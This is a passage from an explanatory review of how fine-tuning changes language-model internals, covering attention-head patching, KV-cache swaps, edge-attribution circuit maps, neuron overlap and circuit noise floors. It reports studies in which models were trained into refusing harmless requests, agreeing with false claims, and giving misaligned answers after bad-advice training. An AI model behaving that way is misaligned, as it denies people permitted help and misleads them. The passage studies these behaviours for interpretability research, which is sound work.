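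Replacing the five heads left the medical model with 59% of its original misalignment and the other two models with about a quarter of theirs. If the base model's own rate is close to zero, almost all of this remainder must come from changes that do not pass through the selected heads, or from other components that compensate for the replacement. The search did not test MLP blocks as separate units or any of the 208 heads from layer 23 onwards, so the rest of the mechanism could be a few components in those places or many weak ones.

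The five heads aren't necessarily where the effect begins either, because their outputs also include the effects of earlier adapters, some of them in MLP blocks. Restoring the base weights in these heads alone, while keeping the rest of the adapter, would show how much of the effect begins there.

The sample is also small. Each rate in the table comes from nine prompts with 16 answers per prompt, and the random rates average ten such runs. All the models share one base model, and each came from a single training run. The results support the idea that attention heads common to the three models carry much of the misalignment, but they don't show that the same would hold for a different base model, or even for a second training run.

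### Which token positions carry the change

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) processed each token with either the base or the fine-tuned weights to find the tokens at which the trained change matters. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films. The test prompt named one actor, and the model had to supply the other. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

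Accuracy nearly matched the fine-tuned model's when the fine-tuned weights were used only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer. When they were used everywhere except those two places, accuracy stayed near zero. Recall of the new facts therefore depended on using the fine-tuned weights at a small part of the prompt.

In some cases, using the fine-tuned weights at either place was enough. They could add information about the co-star while processing the first actor's name, for the base weights to retrieve later, or they could recall the fact at the last token after the base weights had processed the name.

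Nief and colleagues traced the last-token route further with a second fine-tuned model, trained on text in the same format but without the tested facts. Some of the necessary attention changes came from learning the format, while the facts depended on MLP blocks in the final layers. It would have been hard to separate these steps with an activation swap, because replacing the residual stream at the last token also overwrites everything earlier layers put there.

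In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) asked whether a fine-tuned model processes the prompt differently, or processes it much as before and differs only when it generates the answer. To find out, they swapped the KV cache between the two models. This cache stores the key and value vectors that each layer computes for earlier tokens. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can affect later ones only through these vectors.

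Loos and Eberle had the base model write its answer using a cache from the fine-tuned model, and vice versa. Each model kept its own weights. They swapped the cache for all prompt tokens except the last, then for the entire prompt, and finally for both the prompt and the answer as the model generated it.

They trained rank-32 adapters for 12 behaviours on each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The behaviours fell into three groups.

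| Behaviours | Base model with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with the base cache |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions: answering in German, using only lowercase, refusing harmless requests, reasoning step by step when told not to | Behaviour mostly appears | Behaviour mostly disappears |
| Dispositions: misalignment after three kinds of bad advice, agreeing with false claims about geography | Behaviour appears to a substantial degree if the cache covers the whole prompt | Behaviour mostly disappears |
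| Capabilities: extracting data, parsing sentences into a formal structure, transcribing Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation | Behaviour mostly does not appear | Behaviour mostly remains |

For German, most of the adapter's effect occurred before the model began the answer. The base model could already write German, and the fine-tuned cache was enough to make it do so. For parsing, the base model still failed with the fine-tuned cache, so it needed the fine-tuned weights while generating.

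The groups are not perfectly uniform. In Qwen2.5-7B, swapping the cache in either direction only partly changed the lowercase behaviour. The base model sometimes gave correct pronunciations when using the fine-tuned model's cache. Agreement with false claims was more sensitive than the other behaviours to how much of the cache Loos and Eberle swapped, including whether they swapped the part for the answer.

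The misalignment results also rest on fairly rare events. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model never did so with its own cache, but did 4.8% of the time when the cache for both the prompt and the answer came from the fine-tuned model. Loos and Eberle cite Zhao and others, who restored aligned behaviour in misaligned models by using the base model's cache for everything before the user's question.

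Swapping parts between models can break the resulting hybrid. When the fine-tuned model had to parse sentences using the base model's cache for both the prompt and its own growing answer, 17% to 41% of its outputs ended in repetitive loops. The loss of correct answers in that test therefore partly reflects this breakdown. Loops were rare in nearly all the other tests, and a language model rated a subset of the answers about as coherent as those from the unaltered models.

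### A few positions, but every layer

Loos and Eberle also swapped the cache one token at a time. They scored the result from 0 (next-token probabilities match the base model's) to 1 (they match the fine-tuned model's). In Qwen2.5-7B, the score for several behaviours rose sharply within the standard system prompt, which comes before the user's question. The question usually added little. The score jumped again at the tokens that separate the question from the answer, especially the last one, and this jump was large for the dispositions.

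Qwen3.5-4B has no system prompt in its default format. Its score for conventions and dispositions was still only 0.02 to 0.17 after the fine-tuned cache covered everything up to the end of the question. Nearly all of the shift came in the few fixed tokens after the question.

These positions contain the same tokens in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning puts the new behaviour there for that reason, much like a learned steering vector. This fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that much of an adapter's effect can come from a constant shift, particularly the one it adds at the last prompt token.

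The score measures the model's probabilities on a fixed answer, so a jump does not guarantee that the model would show the behaviour when writing freely. The score can also change because the hybrid moves away from both original models. Still, the broad pattern agrees with the tests in which the models wrote their own answers.

A behaviour that depends on a few token positions can still involve many components. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cache for one token holds 28,672 numbers across all 28 layers. Swapping the cache shows at which positions the change matters, but not which of the heads that read from or contributed to it are responsible. The test of the five misalignment heads doesn't show which positions matter, because it replaced the heads' outputs at every token. Replacing those outputs only at the last few prompt tokens would show whether the two experiments act on parts of the same mechanism.

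The failure to transfer capabilities is also specific to ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, which usually did not put them in the cache. Loos and Eberle cite other studies in which researchers trained the cache contents directly and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, so a cache can carry a capability.

### The training method can move the behaviour

Loos and Eberle found that the answer for German changed with the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. In Qwen2.5-7B, they swapped the cache for every prompt token except the last. At LoRA learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0002, the fine-tuned cache alone was enough to make the base model answer in German 78% to 97% of the time.

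The fine-tuned model's dependence on its own cache varied strongly with the learning rate. At 0.00001 and below, giving it the base model's cache eliminated the German answers. With the same swap, 64% of its answers were still in German at 0.0001, and 86% at 0.0002. Stronger training had added a second route to German answers, in which the new weights could produce German during generation even after the base model had processed the prompt.

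LoRA rank mattered only at higher learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.00001, German disappeared with the base cache at every rank from 1 to 512. At 0.00005, 10% to 17% of answers remained in German at ranks up to 8, compared with 65% at rank 512.

Full fine-tuning followed a similar pattern at learning rates about eight times lower. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the fully fine-tuned models still answered in German 60% to 62% of the time with the base model's cache, while the LoRA model did not. Updating only the matrices that LoRA adapts, without a limit on rank, gave nearly the same results as updating every parameter. The difference therefore seems to come from the less restricted update rather than from training more parts of the model.

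Full fine-tuning changed the model more at a learning rate of 0.00003. The fine-tuned model almost always answered in German, and still did so 97% of the time with the base model's cache. The base model now answered in German only 21% of the time when given the fine-tuned model's cache. Training had moved most of the behaviour from prompt processing to generation.

German answers with the base cache also increased in Llama and Qwen3.5 at higher LoRA learning rates, and refusal followed the same pattern in Qwen2.5. The trend was less clear for misalignment. Capabilities changed little, and even at a LoRA learning rate of 0.0001, the fine-tuned cache did not enable the base model to parse sentences or extract data.

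## Circuit maps before and after fine-tuning

Patching components one at a time is slow, and a circuit map also has to cover the connections between them. A model with 400 attention heads and MLP blocks has up to 79,800 connections from an earlier component to a later one. Researchers therefore estimate the effect of each patch instead of carrying it out when they map a circuit at several points during training.

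### Estimating a patch from its gradient

Let M be the quantity an experimenter measures, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. A component has activation a on the normal prompt and a′ on the altered one, so patching in a′ changes M by M(a′) − M(a). Attribution patching approximates that change with a straight line:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a).

The gradient ∇M(a) is the rate at which M changes with each number in the activation. If a is (1, 2), a′ is (0, 4) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.1), the estimate is −1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = −0.3. Scoring every component in the model takes three passes: one run on each of the two prompts to get the activations, and one backward pass (the step that computes gradients during training) to get the gradients.

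Connections need only a small extension. Because the residual stream is a sum, patching the edge from an earlier component u to a later component v changes one term of v's input and leaves every other reader's input alone. If u and u′ now stand for the earlier component's two outputs, v's input shifts by u′ − u (ignoring normalisation), and the estimate is

(u′ − u) · ∇ᵥM,

where ∇ᵥM is the gradient with respect to v's input. This is edge attribution patching, or EAP.

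The estimate is exact only if M is a straight line between the two activations. For example, M(a) = min(a, 1) rises with a up to 1 and then stays flat. If a moves from 2 to 0, the true change in M is 0 − 1 = −1. The gradient at a = 2 is 0, so using it gives an estimate of 0 and misses the drop. Using the gradient at a = 0, which is 1, gives −2, twice the true change.

Errors like this can create a false difference between the maps of two models. Suppose fine-tuning raises a component's activation on the normal prompt from 0.9 to 1.1, while the altered prompt still gives 0. The true effect of the patch goes from −0.9 to −1, so the component has become slightly more important. But the estimate from the normal prompt's gradient goes from −0.9 to 0, and the component disappears from the map.

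Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the slope along the whole path:

M(a′) − M(a) = (a′ − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + t(a′ − a)) dt.

In the example with a moving from 2 to 0, the slope is 0 for half of the path and 1 for the other half. The average slope is 0.5, and 0.5 × (−2) gives the correct change of −1. In practice, researchers average the slope over a few points. Five points, at 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, have slopes of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average of 0.6 gives an estimate of −1.2, which is much closer than 0 or −2 but still off by a fifth.

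The method is called EAP-IG when applied to edges. It still evaluates one edge at a time, so two redundant edges can both score near zero even if the average is exact.

### Arithmetic that the base model gets wrong

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, used EAP-IG on tasks where fine-tuning has a lot of room to improve accuracy. Before fine-tuning, their main model, Pythia-1.4B, correctly answers 46.9% of addition and subtraction problems with numbers up to 100, and 9.9% with numbers up to 500. It continues 15.7% of number sequences correctly and finds the least common multiple in 18.8% of problems. The other tasks were multiplication and division, and computing values of a linear function. Each altered prompt differed from the original in one feature, such as the operation or one term of the sequence.

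Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA and extracted a circuit from the base model and from ten checkpoints during training, always on examples held out from training. The score of an edge was

|(e′ − e) · (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ + g₅)/5|,

where e and e′ are the activations on the two prompts and the g's are gradients of the loss at five points between them. They kept the top 5% of edges, where earlier work on simpler tasks had kept 1% to 2%, and used the 95th percentile of the scores as the cutoff when comparing the first and last circuits. Because of the absolute value, an edge that helped the right answer before training and hurts it equally afterwards gets the same score both times.

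The circuits were more than 80% faithful on most tasks, even in the base model. The lowest figure was 77.5%, for addition and subtraction before fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues altered part of the dataset and extracted the circuits again, those from the base and fine-tuned models changed much less than those from a randomly initialised model.

A faithful circuit can reproduce the model's wrong answers, so high faithfulness does not mean that the base model had a working circuit for arithmetic. The two maps therefore describe a failing procedure and a successful one, and one would expect large differences between them.

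Wang and colleagues found that edges changed two to three times as much as nodes during fine-tuning. They measured this by counting the nodes and edges that entered or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints, dividing each count by the size of the initial circuit, and averaging over the checkpoints. Fewer nodes and edges changed as accuracy rose. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, while new and deleted edges clustered in the middle layers. The early layers hardly changed.

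Full fine-tuning gave very similar curves to LoRA, with edges again changing much more than nodes. So did AdaLoRA and IA3, two other methods that train few parameters. IA3 trains the fewest and changed the circuit least. On addition and subtraction, the pattern also held in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, and the largest model changed most.

### Same nodes, different edges

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires connections between components already in the circuit. But some of the contrast between components and connections follows from how these circuits are defined. A component leaves the circuit only when it has lost all its edges. In a model with 400 components and 79,800 possible edges, a 5% circuit keeps 3,990 edges, or about 20 per component. Two such circuits chosen at random would therefore each contain nearly all 400 components, so their Jaccard index would be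 near 1 for nodes but about 0.026 for edges.

Real scores are less even than that, with many edges running through a few components, and nodes did enter and leave the circuits in this study. Still, high node similarity is weak evidence that the mechanism survived, and one would expect almost any disturbance to change edges more than nodes.

Changes in edge scores are also weak evidence of where the change began. An edge's score multiplies the difference in u's output between the original and altered prompts by the gradient at v's input. The score can therefore change because u's output changes, because v processes its input differently, or because a later component makes more use of v's output. If one early head doubles its response to the altered prompt, the scores of all its outgoing edges can double. There may be several hundred of these edges, so a change in a single component could account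 for hundreds of changed edges in the map.

If the circuits before and after fine-tuning each keep the top-scoring 5% of edges, they have the same number of edges, so every addition forces a deletion. Suppose a circuit keeps five edges, with scores of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the next edge scores 5. Fine-tuning raises that edge to 6.5 and changes nothing else. The new map shows one edge added and one deleted, although no connection became weaker. The number of additions equals the number of deletions because of the cutoff, but the layers in which they occur may reflect an effect of fine-tuning.

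A percentile cutoff also hides uniform strengthening, because the map would stay the same if fine-tuning doubled every score. A fixed cutoff has the opposite problem, since the same doubling would add many edges and remove none. An edge whose score fluctuates around the cutoff can also inflate the counts between checkpoints, because each entry and exit counts as a change even if the edge ends where it started. How often this happens depends partly on how repeatable the EAP-IG scores are.

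The edge overlap between tasks gives some sense of how large a change from fine-tuning is. Wang and colleagues found that 51 of the 100 highest-scoring edges for addition and subtraction were also in the top 100 for multiplication and division, and 42 were in the top 100 for number sequences. For a two-step task such as (61 − 45) × 45, a circuit made by merging the circuits for the two steps shared 69 of its top 100 edges with the circuit extracted directly. Much of each map therefore seems to deal with arithmetic in general, or with the shared format of the prompts.

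### Why earlier studies found less change

Earlier studies mostly found that fine-tuning strengthened existing circuits. Wang and colleagues think this is because those studies either chose tasks the base model could already do or fine-tuned on general data instead of data for the task. GPT-2, for example, is already right about 98% of the time on the John-and-Mary task. When a model has little left to learn, fine-tuning is less likely to reorganise its circuits.

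That is plausible, but the studies also differ in what they counted. The entity-tracking study by Prakash and others compared sets of attention heads and the roles they played. A method that compares only nodes would have found little change in Wang and colleagues' models too. Separating the two explanations would require running the same edge-based method on tasks the base model had mastered and on tasks it had not.

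Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, come close to this. They used full fine-tuning on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and extracted circuits whose nodes were individual weight matrices. Rather than counting edges above a cutoff, they added up how much every edge's effect had changed:

distance = Σ |effect after − effect before|,

scaled to allow for differences between tasks. This measure registers a connection that becomes stronger or weaker without entering or leaving the circuit.

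Fine-tuning changed circuits less for tasks the model had already mastered, as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts, but the changes were still considerable. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name lost many of its important components, although accuracy was above 85% before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues report substantial change even in a test where accuracy started at 100%. Previous mastery therefore seems to explain only part of the disagreement.

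They also found that attention matrices moved more than MLP matrices. They suggest that attention carries skills, which shift easily, while MLP blocks carry knowledge, which is harder to change. In one experiment, which trained a model to forget hazardous biology, the distance was 0.84 for attention and 0.57 for MLPs.

In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues measured how well edge rankings agreed between circuits extracted from two different samples of the data. The rank correlation was 0.78 for attention and 0.96 for MLPs. They interpret low agreement as a sign that the model has not yet consolidated the task, but it may also mean that the attention scores contain more random error. Because the distance adds absolute values, errors accumulate instead of cancelling, so attention could show a larger distance even if both parts had changed equally.

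### Whether the important neurons stay the same

Studies of single neurons seem to disagree more sharply. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selected the 200 most important neurons for each of three tasks, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models. The table shows how many of these neurons were selected in both the base and instruction-tuned versions.

| Task | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-3B |
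|---|---:|---:|
| Refusing requests | 17 of 200 | 28 of 200 |
| Naming capitals | 29 of 200 | 58 of 200 |
| Matching verb to subject | 39 of 200 | 24 of 200 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed which layers contained the chosen neurons. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, 82% to 87% of them were in the last three layers, and the base models had a similar concentration. The paper concludes that fine-tuning replaced the circuit with a different one in the same layers.

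Seventeen out of 200 is still well above chance. If these are neurons in the wide layers of the MLP blocks, with 8,192 per layer, two random sets of 200 drawn from the last three layers alone would share fewer than two on average. But two lists from the same unchanged model might also share far fewer than 200.

Other work points towards stability. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) looked for "keystone" neurons, small sets with an outsized influence on the model. Base and instruction-tuned versions shared most of these neurons in Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many parallel MLP blocks. The overlap was substantially lower in Gemma 3, although their distribution across layers again stayed the same.

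*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) correlated the importance of neurons before and after each stage of training. After the base models were trained on example answers, the median correlation was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella. Later training on preferences changed neuron importance very little, with medians above 0.99 for both models. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* found a few layers whose removal reduced mathematical performance the most, by as much as 80%. The same layers remained the important ones after every kind of further training it examined.

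These results can both be true because the correlation covers all neurons, while the overlap covers only the top 200. The overall ranking can stay stable even when many of the top neurons change. If importance scores followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.85 would leave only a little over a third of the top 0.15% in place, because small changes reorder neurons with nearly equal scores. Someone who plans to monitor or delete specific neurons needs the top list to be stable, which a high overall correlation does not guarantee.

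### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Most of the circuit maps above come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. Earlier studies found that RL often damages a model's existing abilities less than SFT does. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, asked whether RL also damages circuits less.

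They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and found circuits of attention heads by learning a mask instead of using gradients. Each head h has a mask value m between 0 and 1, and its activation becomes

(1 − m) × (activation on the normal prompt) + m × (activation on the altered prompt).

Training pushes the masks towards values that make the altered prompt's answer likely while switching as few heads as possible. A head with a mask near 1 therefore carries information that the answer depends on. Rojas Nunez and colleagues call a head vulnerable if SFT weakens it more than RL does:

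m(SFT) < m(RL) − δ,

where δ is a small margin. They call the overall idea differential circuit vulnerability. The definition works in one direction only, so it can't identify heads that RL weakens more.

The base model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 heads. After SFT, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones. After RL, it had about 296 and included 68%. In the training runs that reached high scores on the new task, the circuit kept 59.0% of the original heads under SFT and 72.5% under RL after two passes through the data. SFT learned the task faster and caused more forgetting, although the RL model's output probabilities had moved further from the base model's.

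A random set of 265 heads would contain 46% of the base circuit on average, and a random set of 296 would contain 51%. The overlap after SFT was only about 6 percentage points above chance, compared with about 17 after RL. Either SFT reorganised the heads almost completely or the mask method finds a rather different set each time it runs. Training several masks on the unchanged base model would distinguish these possibilities.

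The RL run also started from the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. The higher overlap could therefore mean that RL restored heads that SFT had displaced. Because the circuits are for the science questions, they do not directly show what happened to the skills the model forgot.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues say that SFT concentrates the new task in a few specialist heads, while RL spreads it over many. In their tests, more heads were both necessary and sufficient after SFT, which supports some difference in concentration. But a circuit of 265 heads, 46% of the total, is not localised in any ordinary sense. Neither method mainly changed the heads most necessary to the base model, as the correlation between a head's necessity and the change in its mask was −0.125 for SFT and 0.022 for RL.

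### Training only what the map picks out

If a circuit map identifies the parts that fine-tuning needs to change, training those parts should work better than training others. Wang and colleagues tested this with CircuitLoRA. They gave rank-32 adapters to the five layers whose edges had changed most between the base and fine-tuned circuits, and rank-8 adapters to the other layers. They compared this with giving the higher rank to five random layers, and with ordinary LoRA at rank 16, which has slightly more parameters. The table shows accuracy averaged over five training runs.

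| Task | Base model | LoRA, rank 16 | Five random layers | Five chosen layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sums with numbers up to 300 | 18.3% | 78.4% | 77.5% | 82.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Number sequences | 15.7% | 83.4% | 81.7% | 92.2% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.2% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| Linear functions | 32.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 99.4% |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.46% over standard LoRA. This figure matches the mean percentage-point difference from rank-16 LoRA across these tasks and four more ranges of sums. The sequence task accounts for 40% of the total gain. On that task, the chosen layers had a learning rate of 0.0006, twice that of the other layers and of standard LoRA, so some of the gain may come from the higher learning rate rather than the choice of layers.

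The result doesn't show that the new skill is confined to five layers, because every other layer also had an adapter. Choosing the layers also requires knowing the circuit after fine-tuning, so one has to fine-tune the model once before choosing them.

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues trained only the 800 weight matrices identified in a circuit map of the base model. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 randomly chosen matrices with the same proportions of attention and MLP matrices. Larger circuits did outperform random selections of the same size, as did a circuit taken from a model that had already completed ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues conclude that a map of the base model becomes outdated as training proceeds.

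Three of the same researchers then tried to predict the fine-tuned model's map before fine-tuning. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) claim that, for new tasks, the neurons that seem important before fine-tuning "differ drastically" from those that govern the final model. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, a much smaller unit than a neuron in an MLP block.

Their method starts with a tiny amount of training, using 1% of the data and 1% of the normal learning rate, to find the direction in which the weights begin to move. Let E be a weight's importance as estimated by attribution patching, θ the base model's weights, Δ the small step and S the rate at which E changes as the weights change. The predicted importance after full training is

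E(θ) + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔ)] · KΔ,

where K sets how far to continue in the same direction. If a weight starts with an importance of 2, and S is 0.5 at the start and 1.5 after a total distance of 4, the prediction is 2 + ½ × 2 × 4 = 6. Chen and colleagues average over ten values of K, since nobody knows in advance how far training will go. The formula assumes that training continues in roughly a straight line.

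They then trained only the 20% of weights in Mistral-7B with the highest predicted importance, and compared the result with other ways of choosing.

| Weights trained | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---:|---:|
| All weights | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| A random 20% | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Most important in the base model | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| Most important after the tiny training step | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Predicted to be most important after full training | 98.5% | 98.8% |

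The predicted weights were clearly the best choice under this training recipe. The weights that mattered in the base model did no better than random ones on logic but beat them by 12 points on arithmetic.

The table is weaker evidence that the mechanism itself moves because training all the weights scored only 15.7%, which is close to chance. The arithmetic questions in the paper's examples are multiple choice with seven options, so guessing would score about 14%. The low score suggests that the training recipe suited full fine-tuning badly, and some of the advantage of training smaller sets of weights may come from avoiding that problem.

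Even rankings taken after the tiny training step raised arithmetic accuracy from 55.8% to 87.2%. Assuming the same batch size, the learning steps involved would total roughly 1/30,000 of those in the full run, so the weights can hardly have moved. The ranking may be very sensitive, or the step may reveal which weights the training data affect most. Neither explanation requires the model to have replaced one mechanism with another.

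Constructive Circuit Amplification, which Prakash and colleagues used to improve a model's mathematics by updating a small set of components, selects those components differently. For each problem, the researchers generate one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model. They then find the token where the incorrect solution goes wrong by giving the model longer and longer beginnings of it until the model can no longer finish correctly. In one problem about absent pupils, after the model had written that six girls were absent, "but", continuing with "the" led to the right answer and "no" led to the wrong one.

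They then learn a mask over attention heads and MLP neurons that multiplies each output h by 1 + m, so a mask value of 1 doubles it. The mask minimises

−(score of the right token − score of the wrong token) + λ × (sum of the mask values),

where a larger λ selects fewer components. Finally, they update only the selected components, for at most 50 steps, and keep the version that does best on validation problems. The accuracy gains came on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with varying names and numbers, and the update had little effect on three tests of general knowledge and truthfulness.

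This supports the idea that a localised change can be enough, but only for skills the model already partly has, because the procedure requires the model to produce at least one correct solution. It does not test whether so few components would be enough for tasks like those Wang and colleagues chose, which the base model usually gets wrong.

The selected components can also number in the thousands. Gemma-2-9B, the model in the example about absent pupils, has about 603,000 heads and neurons that such a mask can select. If the smallest share that Prakash and colleagues report, 1.59%, were enough in this model, the update would still change about 9,600 of them.

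## How much of a measured circuit change is measurement error

Mapping a circuit in the base model and again in the fine-tuned model will almost always give two different circuits. Fine-tuning may not be the cause, because mapping an unchanged model with two different samples of prompts also tends to give different circuits. The difference between two circuits from the same model is the noise floor. If the base and fine-tuned circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.45, and two circuits from the base model have an index of 0.9, fine-tuning has probably changed something. If the two base-model circuits have an index of only 0.5, most of the apparent change could have appeared without fine-tuning.

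Zuo and colleagues' repeated layer selections gave a rough noise floor for layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) reports many more measurements, for circuits made of edges.

### One model, mapped many times

The experiments used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were the John-and-Mary sentences, matching a verb to its subject, and completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

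Patching every edge in GPT-2 small on every prompt, with no gradient approximation, showed that an edge's effect varied a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. When the same effects were estimated with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The approximation therefore adds noise, but a perfect estimate would still vary with the choice of prompts.

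Averaging over prompts reduces this variation, but what remains can still change which edges make the cutoff. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.97, and the circuit has room for only one of them. With 100 prompts and a standard deviation of half the mean, each measured average has a standard error of about 0.05. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge gets the higher score about a third of the time. If the standard deviation equals the mean, this happens about 42% of the time.

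To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random from the original dataset so that some repeat and others are left out. They made 100 datasets this way and mapped a circuit on each with EAP-IG. In separate tests, they generated new datasets from the same source or paraphrased the prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits from the same model.

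| Task | Model | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| John and Mary | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| John and Mary | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| John and Mary | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
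| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The two Llama models are a base model and its instruction-tuned version. On the later-year task, two maps of the base model agree with an index only slightly above 0.35, and two maps of the instruction-tuned model agree with an index slightly below it. An index of 0.35 between one map of each model is therefore not enough to conclude that instruction tuning reorganised the circuit.

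The verb-agreement circuit in GPT-2 small slightly inflates the average of 0.561 for resampled prompts, because it consisted of a single edge that appeared in every resample. Without that circuit, the average is 0.50. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under the bootstrap is above 0.8, and the one-edge circuit is the only one in the table that meets this threshold.

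The resampling test and the new-dataset test probably differed in something besides the source of their prompts, so we can't conclude that resampling matters more than new data. Bootstrap resampling is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset, so the two tests should give similar results if all else is equal, but they didn't. The circuits also differed in quality. On the John-and-Mary task in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from resampled prompts disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets.

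Many of these circuits were also very small. With the usual settings, the Llama circuits had 7 to 26 edges, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the top 5% of all edges in their study of arithmetic. The value 0.561 therefore can't be used as the noise floor for another study. A noise floor has to be measured with the same model, task, method and circuit size as the comparison it is used for.

Using the same prompts for the base and fine-tuned models removes some of the noise, since an unusual sample affects both circuit maps. But it can also make measurement error appear to be zero, because two maps of an unchanged model on identical prompts should be identical. A difference between the base and fine-tuned models could still be peculiar to those prompts. Repeating the comparison on many resampled prompt sets would show which edges change consistently.

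Wang and colleagues used a randomly initialised model for comparison in their stability check. For claims about fine-tuning, it is more useful to compare with the change between the base and fine-tuned models.

### When the settings change the map

Researchers also have to choose how to combine scores from different prompts and what to put in place of a patched activation. Méloux and colleagues varied these choices while keeping the model and data fixed. For the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they found their reference circuit by summing the scores and patching in average activations. When they instead took the median score and patched in activations from the altered prompt, the Jaccard index between the resulting circuit and the reference circuit was 0.086.

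The circuits had 28 and 10 edges, so the index could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36. An index of 0.086 means they shared three edges. Changing only the type of patching gave a 16-edge circuit with an index of 0.571, or 16/28, so all its edges were in the reference circuit. The switch to the median, alone or combined with the new patching, must account for most of the disagreement.

Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small by varying several settings at once. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 94 in at least 30% of them, and only a handful in more than 80%. Most edges never appeared, so the method does not choose at random, but few edges are found regardless of the settings. Méloux and colleagues note that their index counts all edges equally, so it could miss a stable core of important ones.

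The strength of the alteration also matters. Another test on GPT-2 small altered the input by adding random noise to the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens), raising the noise level in steps from 0.01 to 5. The circuit changed with the noise level, and its stability varied most at around 0.2. A fine-tuned model may be more or less sensitive than its base model to the same alteration, so the test could be harsher for one of them even with identical settings.

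### Several circuits can pass the same test

The two circuits that shared three edges did about equally well, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. Similar error rates alone are weak evidence that both circuits explain the behaviour. On the John-and-Mary task in the same model, five circuits with 3 to 12 edges all had an error of 69%, which would be expected if circuits this small hardly affect the output.

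Still, there are networks in which different circuits are equally good explanations. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a simple example based on exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and has six components:

- A outputs x₂.
- B and C both output x₁.
- D and E both output x₁ XOR x₂.
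- F always outputs 0.

The network combines all six outputs with XOR. B cancels C and D cancels E, so the result is always x₂. Component A alone gives the same result. B and D together also give x₂, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂. Both circuits match the network on every input and neither has an unnecessary component, but their Jaccard index is 0.

If a researcher found A in the base model and B with D in the fine-tuned model, training would seem to have replaced the entire circuit, but both models might contain both circuits. Testing each circuit in the other model would show whether they do. Prakash and colleagues did part of this when they tested LLaMA-7B's entity-tracking circuit in the fine-tuned models.

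The example also shows how a search can stop too early. The set A, B and C works, and removing any one member breaks it, but removing B and C together leaves A, which works alone. A search that removes one component at a time could therefore return all three components when A is enough.

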